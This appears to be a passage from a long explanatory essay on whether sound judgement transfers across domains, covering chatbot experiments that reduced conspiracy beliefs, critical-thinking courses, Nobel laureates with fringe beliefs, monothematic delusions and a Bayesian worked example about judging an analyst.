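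In 2026 the same three researchers published a replication, *Just the Facts*, that removed one feature of the conversations at a time. The standard conversation again lowered belief, by about 13 points more than a conversation on another subject. But participants rated only the theory they had discussed, so the replication cannot show whether the effect would again carry over to other beliefs.

Belief fell by 10.9 points after the standard conversation but by only 3.8 when the chatbot was told to persuade people without facts or reasoning, so much of the effect came from facts and reasoning. In the first of the two experiments, nearly half the chatbot's claims were specific facts, such as that a rod along the top edge held out the flag on the moon, which doesn't help anyone judge other theories. Only about 7% concerned logic or standards of evidence, such as the argument that a faked landing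 would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for fifty years, which also applies to other theories. That share was about 20% in the second experiment, which used a newer model. Because most of the content was specific to the theory being discussed, we would expect most of the effect to be too.

Trust in the chatbot has less support as an explanation. In an extra sample of 101 people in the 2024 study, trust in AI rose after the conversation, but that sample had no control group. In data pooled from three experiments, people who trusted AI more also changed their minds more. However, those with low trust still lowered their belief by about 11 points more than controls, so trust was not necessary. It is also unclear why trusting a chatbot would change someone's opinion of a theory it never mentioned, unless the person assumed it would reject that theory too.

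Participants who guessed the purpose of the study may have lowered their ratings to please the researchers. In *Just the Facts*, telling people in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds would have made the purpose clearer, but their ratings did not fall more than other people's. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, tested the same possibility with 1,224 Americans who believed at least one conspiracy theory about Jews. Some argued about the theory with a chatbot, and others talked about working from home. A third group also talked about working from home but then read a message saying that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

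The argument lowered belief 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation did, and 9.3 points more than the message did. So participants guessing what the researchers wanted cannot explain most of the effect on the discussed theory. But the message alone lowered belief by about 3.8 points, close to the 4.7-point drop in belief in the undiscussed theories in the 2024 experiment. A hint that the researchers disapprove of conspiracy theories could therefore produce much of that drop. Costello's team replies that people are unlikely to remember what researchers wanted after a month or two. That is reasonable, but a participant would need to remember only that the researchers had argued against a conspiracy theory.

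Rabb's team also measured whether changing a belief about Jews changed attitudes towards them. On average it did not, but among the 266 people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews, ratings rose 7.3 points more than among controls. The chatbot's facts were about Jews, so they may have improved these ratings directly rather than by changing the belief. The researchers interpret the rise as evidence that conspiracy beliefs contribute to prejudice, and cite a British experiment in which hearing a conspiracy theory increased prejudice.

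Greater caution fits the 2024 results best, though guessing may also have contributed to them. The evidence that the theories support one another is weaker because the published figures are averages across all the theories. If giving up one theory removes a reason to believe another, belief should fall most in theories that blame the same culprit. Breaking down the results by culprit would test this.

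These experiments also measure beliefs almost entirely within one domain. None of the reported results show whether people who gave up a theory about Kennedy also became less likely to believe in ghosts, horoscopes or homeopathy. If the conversation mainly made people slower to accept claims about conspiracies, their beliefs about ghosts might not change at all. The experiments also don't show whether argument can change any of the causes researchers have proposed for unfounded beliefs in general, such as seeing patterns in noise.

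### Courses on science and nonsense

University courses on critical thinking cover more domains and last much longer. Dyer and Hall (2018), in *Effect of Critical Thinking Education on Epistemically Unwarranted Beliefs in College Students*, studied the course "Science and Nonsense" at California State University, Fresno. Students learned about logical fallacies, biases and the reliability of sources, and applied these lessons to a different questionable claim each week. They began with claims that few people have a personal stake in, such as Bigfoot, and ended with more sensitive ones, such as homeopathy and climate change denial.

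At the start and end of the semester, students rated 37 unfounded claims from 1 (certainly false) to 5 (certainly true). The researchers compared 144 students in the "Science and Nonsense" course with 165 taking classes in research methods and 196 in unrelated classes. Among students in the course, the average rating fell from 2.6 to 2.0, and the average number of claims a student believed fell from 10.7 to 5.9. Beliefs hardly changed among students in unrelated classes.

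Three instructors taught the course and chose different topics, so the researchers could compare the claims each class had covered with those it had not. Belief fell by 0.81 points for the claims covered and by 0.49 points for the others. The second drop was about 60% of the first, roughly twice the share in the chatbot experiment. This would make sense if people learn more that they can apply to other claims from a semester of practice with general principles than from eight minutes of facts about one theory.

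However, some of the claims a class had not covered were closely related to those it had. The survey included alien abduction, visiting spacecraft, Area 51 and ancient astronauts, and a lesson on one of these provides arguments against the rest. Each student also wrote a final paper on a claim the class had not covered, so they had studied at least one "untaught" topic.

The research methods classes serve as a comparison because they taught how scientists design studies but not how to recognise pseudoscience. Belief in the paranormal fell only from 2.4 to 2.3 in these classes, and the overall average stayed at 2.7 after rounding. Knowing how to run an experiment apparently does little to change paranormal beliefs, as Yudkowsky feared when he wrote about scientists who believe in spirits. However, the students in these classes differed from the others, as most were in their last two years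 and 93% were studying social science.

Students had also chosen their courses, and those who chose "Science and Nonsense" were more sceptical from the start than students in the unrelated classes. Taking the course still predicted lower belief at the end when the researchers controlled for initial belief, gender, subject and year of study. But students who signed up for the course may have been more ready to change their minds, and only random assignment could rule out such differences.

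At the start of the course, students' SAT scores correlated at −.54 with total unfounded belief, so a student above the median on the test had a 68% chance of being below the median in unfounded belief. But SAT scores did not predict how much a student's total changed. The course therefore seems to have worked about equally well for stronger and weaker students.

Belief in health claims changed most, from 3.4 to 2.5. Belief in conspiracy theories changed least, from 2.0 to 1.7, partly because few students believed them to begin with. Dyer and Hall suggest that belief in conspiracy theories is hard to change because it involves distrust of official sources, which may include university lecturers.

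The survey also contained 12 true statements, such as that NASA was exploring Mars with remotely controlled vehicles. The researchers used them to detect careless answering but did not report whether belief in them had fallen. It is therefore unclear whether the course taught students to tell true claims from false ones or only to answer "false" more often. Students may also have reported what the course had taught them to say. One of the researchers collected the surveys, and the instructors never saw individual answers, but students who had spent a semester on "Science and Nonsense" would still know which answer about Bigfoot the course favored. Dyer and Hall note that earlier studies found similar changes whether or not the answers were anonymous.

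Some evidence suggests that changes in belief can carry over beyond one group of related topics. In 2017 McLaughlin and McGill reported on two sections of a history course that taught students to examine claims critically. According to the abstract published by North Carolina State University, the students' unfounded beliefs declined compared with those of a control class, most in the section for honours students. Jacobs, a journalist, wrote in *America Needs a Crash Course in Critical Thinking* that scepticism learned in one field had made students less likely to accept questionable claims in an unrelated one. This scepticism is closer to the skill Yudkowsky and Alexander had in mind than anything in the chatbot experiments, but the study covered only two sections of one course.

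Researchers know less about whether such courses improve reasoning itself. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) note that nearly all American universities offer these classes, but that there had been little systematic evidence that they teach good reasoning. To test carry-over convincingly, researchers could randomly assign students to a course on, say, false health claims, and later ask them to judge true and false claims about history and economics.

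## Scientists with one fringe belief, confined delusions, and what one belief reveals

Surveys and experiments describe averages, but people who doubt that good judgement carries over between domains often argue from individual cases, especially brilliant scientists who believed something foolish. Doctors have also described patients with one bizarre belief whose other beliefs seem ordinary.

### Newton on alchemy and prophecy

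Isaac Newton copied and wrote about a million words on alchemy, mainly on turning base metals into gold, and did alchemical experiments for about thirty years. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who bought many of these papers at auction, called Newton "the last of the magicians".

*The Problem of Alchemy*, an article in The New Atlantis, argues that Keynes misunderstood alchemy. In Newton's time, alchemy and chemistry were a single experimental field, which also covered making acids, pigments and medicines. The chemist Robert Boyle spent much of his life looking for the philosophers' stone, the substance supposed to produce gold. Leibniz, Newton's rival over the invention of calculus, was also interested in alchemy. The best European chemists did not give up on making gold until the 1720s, at the end of Newton's life. Newton's two laboratory notebooks on alchemy run to 452 pages, and God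 appears in them once, in a passage he copied from another alchemist.

The historian William Newman, quoted in the Deccan Herald, considers it "perfectly reasonable" for Newton to have believed in alchemy, since most experimental scientists of his century did. The belief was false, but Newton knew the field well and experts of the time agreed with him, so it is a poor example of irrationality.

Newton's work on prophecy was further from physics. According to the Newton Project's *Introduction to the Texts*, a guide to the online edition of his papers, he believed that the Book of Revelation, correctly decoded, described the rise and fall of Roman Catholicism. He thought a day in a prophecy stood for a year. He tried to work out the exact dimensions of Solomon's Temple because he took it to be the setting of Revelation.

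Newton was not alone in his study of prophecy either. He built on the system of Joseph Mede, an English scholar, and other Protestants also read Revelation as an attack on Catholicism. He differed in rejecting the doctrine of the Trinity, which he considered a fourth-century corruption. The project's editors found that he mastered the historical sources as few contemporaries did, and that he used the kinds of evidence and proof that suited each subject. If so, his mistake about prophecy came mostly from a premise he shared with other learned people, that the text was a coded history. We can infer little from that mistake about how he weighed evidence in physics.

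### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

Pauling is a better example, because experts rejected his claims while he was making them. He won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for research on the bonds between atoms. Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Nobelists Gone Wild*, trace his interest in vitamins to 1941, when he developed a kidney disease. He went on a low-protein, salt-free diet, took vitamin supplements, and credited the supplements when he improved. He later claimed that 1,000 milligrams of vitamin C a day would reduce the incidence of colds by 45%. He reportedly took at least 12,000 milligrams a day himself, when the recommended amount was 60.

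Pauling also believed that the vitamin could treat cancer. He and Ewan Cameron, a surgeon at a Scottish hospital (*Later Years*, Oregon State University's guide to Pauling's papers), compared 100 patients with advanced cancer who took 10,000 milligrams a day with 1,000 patients from the same hospital who did not. The treated patients survived three to four times as long. But Cameron and Pauling had not matched the groups for age or stage of cancer, so the treated patients may have been healthier to begin with. The Mayo Clinic then ran three trials in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving the vitamin, and found no benefit. Pauling dismissed the results.

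Clinical trials were outside Pauling's field, but he made a similar mistake inside it. In the 1980s the materials scientist Daniel Shechtman reported quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never repeats regularly. The structure of solids was one of Pauling's specialities, yet he resisted the finding until he died (Howes, 2011, *Chemistry World*). According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Adversity, Quasicrystals and a Nobel*, crystallographers changed their definition of a crystal in 1992 to include quasicrystals, and Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in 2011. A reluctance to abandon his positions may have affected Pauling's chemistry as well as his medicine.

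### Other Nobel laureates

Basterfield, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2020), in *The Nobel Disease*, describe Pauling and seven other science laureates who held what they call weird ideas. They counted an idea as weird if it was highly implausible, rejected by essentially all experts, and based mostly on anecdotes or uncorroborated evidence. They left out people who had merely considered such an idea. The table covers the other seven laureates, and its last column is a judgement of how close each belief was to the prize-winning work.

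| Laureate | Prize-winning work | Unfounded claims | Within his field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Shockley, 1956 | The transistor | Genes explain most or all of the gap in average IQ between black and white Americans | No |
| James Watson, 1962 | Structure of DNA | Black people are inherently less intelligent; sunlight increases sexual urges | Partly: genetics, but not psychology |
| Brian Josephson, 1973 | Electric currents in superconductors | Telepathy; water that "remembers" what was dissolved in it; nuclear fusion at room temperature | Partly: fusion is physics |
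| Nikolaas Tinbergen, 1973 | Animal behaviour | Faulty attachment to the mother causes autism, and holding the child cures it | No, though he applied his methods for studying animals |
| Kary Mullis, 1993 | A method of copying DNA | HIV does not cause AIDS; astrology is true | No |
| Louis Ignarro, 1998 | Nitric oxide in blood vessels | A supplement tested on mice will work in people | Yes |
| Luc Montagnier, 2008 | Discovery of HIV | Highly diluted DNA emits electromagnetic waves; vaccines cause autism | Partly: viruses and DNA, but not autism |

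Lilienfeld and colleagues conclude that excellent critical thinking in one domain does not necessarily extend to others. They cite experiments in which people who had learned to solve one puzzle, such as how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it, often failed to solve a superficially different version. But in other experiments, people who learned that large samples give steadier estimates than small ones could apply the rule to many everyday problems.

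The table only partly supports their conclusion. Four of the seven men in it, including Ignarro, made at least one of their mistakes in or near their own field. Ignarro's case may not be a failure of reasoning, since the company selling the supplement had paid him at least $15 million by 2012.

Josephson, Mullis and Montagnier each also held several unfounded beliefs. Mullis doubted that humans are warming the planet, and wrote that he had once met a glowing, talking raccoon that might have been an alien. A general tendency to hold unfounded beliefs would produce people who accept astrology and reject the cause of AIDS, although writers usually cite these men as evidence against such a tendency. But the pattern is only weak evidence for it, because a writer who learns of one odd belief will look for more.

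The prize may have removed some of the criticism that keeps scientists accurate. Montagnier published the claim about diluted DNA in a journal he had founded and edited, which accepted the paper in two days. Ignarro published his study of mice without peer review, a privilege that his academy's journal gave to members. Yudkowsky suspects that such scientists never understood their own methods, but they may have understood them well and relied on colleagues to enforce them.

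### Why a list of cases cannot give a rate

The two publications together name 21 of the more than 600 Nobel laureates in the sciences as having held weird ideas, or at most 3.5%. The true share could be much higher, because nobody has asked the other laureates what they believe.

Writers also choose these cases because they are surprising. A laureate's sensible opinions on medicine would interest few readers, and journalists rarely report the beliefs of an unknown chemistry teacher. Basterfield and colleagues acknowledge that authors can pick cases to suit a hypothesis, and that it is unclear whether laureates are more prone to such errors than other scientists. Finding out would require asking the same questions of a random sample of laureates and of other scientists of similar age in the same fields.

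Even if scientific ability were linked to good judgement elsewhere, there would be many exceptions. Suppose laureates are three standard deviations above the public average in scientific ability, and that this ability correlates at .3 with judgement in other domains. About 17% of them, or 104 in 600, would still have worse judgement there than the average person. At a correlation of .5, about 25 in 600 would. The cases refute the idea that genius guarantees good judgement, but they are compatible with either no correlation or a fairly strong one.

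### Delusions about one subject

Clinical cases are sharper examples of isolated false beliefs. A person with Capgras delusion is convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, such as a wife or father. A person with Cotard delusion believes that they are dead. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay, in *Schizophrenia and monothematic delusions*, call such delusions monothematic because they concern a single theme, and report that they can occur in people whose other beliefs are "entirely unremarkable".

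Other delusions spread over many topics. The mathematician John Nash, who had schizophrenia, believed that aliens were sending him messages through newspapers and that he would become emperor of Antarctica. People like him are closer to Alexander's example of a disorder that makes someone wrong about everything. Capgras delusion can also occur as part of schizophrenia, so a doctor can't tell from its content whether a patient has other delusions and has to ask about other subjects.

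Max Coltheart, an Australian cognitive scientist, explains monothematic delusions by two separate faults. The first gives the person the delusional idea. Seeing a familiar face normally causes a small bodily reaction, which researchers can detect as a change in sweating. A man with Capgras delusion recognises his wife's face but lacks this reaction, so she looks like his wife but feels like a stranger. In Imperfect Cognitions' *More on explaining delusions* (2014), Coltheart agrees that the impostor idea suitably explains this experience. It also correctly predicts that he will have no reaction to her, because people don't normally react this way to strangers.

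The second fault stops the person from rejecting the idea. Some people with damage to the front of the brain lose the same reaction to familiar faces but do not conclude that their relatives are impostors, so the missing reaction is not enough to cause the delusion. In *Delusional belief*, Coltheart attributes the difference to damage to a system in the right half of the brain that evaluates beliefs. *Failure of hypothesis evaluation as a factor in delusional belief* (2021) places the failure at the step where a person compares what an idea predicts with the relevant evidence.

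McKay, in *Delusional Inference*, proposes that patients give too much weight to how well an idea explains their experience. Suppose the husband starts by putting the chance of an impostor at one in a million, and the missing reaction is a thousand times likelier with an impostor than with his wife. He should then put the chance at about one in a thousand and look for another explanation. If he ignored how rare such impostors are and started from even odds, he would be 99.9% sure she was an impostor.

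If a system for evaluating beliefs is damaged, though, it is puzzling that the rest of the patient's beliefs survive. The damage may be general but seldom matter, because the patient formed most of his beliefs before it happened and daily life rarely suggests anything as strange as an impostor. He would then be poor at judging new and bizarre claims, although a survey of his existing beliefs would show nothing wrong. Alternatively, the damage may be partial, so that he can still reject most false ideas, but not an idea that seems to be confirmed every time his wife enters the room. Testing patients on unfamiliar claims would help separate these explanations.

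A third possibility is that there is no second fault. Sullivan-Bissett argues in *Unimpaired abduction to alien abduction* that people can come to believe that aliens abducted them without anything abnormal in how they form or evaluate beliefs. Some of these people have woken unable to move and sensed someone in the room, which happens when the paralysis of dreaming sleep continues after waking. If an odd experience and ordinary reasoning can produce that belief, they may also produce a delusion, and there would be no reason to expect the person's other beliefs to be affected.

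On any of these accounts, the strangeness of a belief is a poor guide to how many other irrational beliefs a person holds. Believing that an impostor has replaced one's wife is much stranger than believing in astrology, but it may be a weaker predictor of a person's opinions on politics or medicine.

### What one belief reveals about an analyst

A fringe belief matters most when the listener cannot check what the person says. In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, Alexander points out that physicists could use Newton's theory of gravity and ignore his work on prophecy. One reader of that essay had used the same argument to recommend an unreliable thinker and later regretted it, partly because listeners do not always notice when someone is misleading them. A client who buys an election forecast cannot check it until the election is over, so they have to judge the forecaster.

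The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that half of all analysts are good, and that 10% of good analysts and 30% of poor ones hold a certain fringe belief. Among 1,000 analysts, 50 good ones and 150 poor ones hold it. Learning that an analyst holds the belief therefore lowers the chance that they are good from 50% to 50 in 200, or 25%. The same calculation works with odds:

odds of being good afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of good analysts with the belief / share of poor analysts with it)

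The odds start at 1 to 1 and fall to 1 to 3. Only the ratio between the two shares matters, so 1% and 3% would give the same answer.

Suppose the analyst also has a track record that is six times likelier from a good analyst than from a poor one. The odds that the analyst is good rise from 1:3 to 2:1, a 67% chance. Without the fringe belief, the same record would give an 86% chance. A colleague who already knew the record should become less confident after learning of the belief, but should still think the analyst is probably good.

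A record this strong need not be long. If good analysts call 75% of close races correctly and poor ones call 60%, each correct call is 1.25 times likelier from a good analyst, and eight correct calls in a row are about six times likelier. Sixteen in a row would raise the chance that the analyst is good to 92%, despite the fringe belief. This assumes the calls are independent, but a polling error can affect many races on the same night.

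The assumed ratio of 3 is probably too high for most fringe beliefs. The table converts correlations into ratios, assuming that both traits follow a bell curve, that the 20% of analysts most prone to unfounded beliefs hold the fringe belief, and that "good" means above the median.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Ratio | Chance of being good, given the belief | Chance given the belief and the record |
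|---|---|---|---|---|
| .17 | Estimated link between belief in false health posts and poor forecasting | 1.5 | 40% | 80% |
| .31 | Tetlock's experts, inside and outside their specialities | 2.1 | 33% | 74% |
| .44 | The ratio assumed in the example | 3.0 | 25% | 67% |
| .63 | Estimated link between skill at judging posts on two medical topics | 6.0 | 14% | 50% |

The ratio should be higher when the belief is close to the person's work. An analyst of drug trials who thinks dandelion root cures cancer is nearer to the last row than the first. The ratio should also be higher for rare beliefs and for beliefs that the person's own party or community rejects. In Goertzel's data, belief in theories about AIDS predicted other beliefs better than belief in the more popular Kennedy theory did. Several unrelated fringe beliefs are stronger evidence than one. Three beliefs with a ratio of 1.5 each would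 lower the chance from 50% to 23% if they were independent among analysts of equal quality. Such beliefs are usually correlated, so the true drop would be smaller.

The ratio should be lower for a belief that most people around the person share, such as the idea that teaching works better when it matches a pupil's learning style. It should also be lower for a belief that comes with a political side, or one that follows from an unusual experience or a personal misfortune. Creationism learned from parents and teachers belongs in this group. If poor analysts were 1.2 times as likely as good ones to have grown up with creationism, learning that an analyst with the record described above did so would lower the chance that the analyst is good from 86% to 83%.
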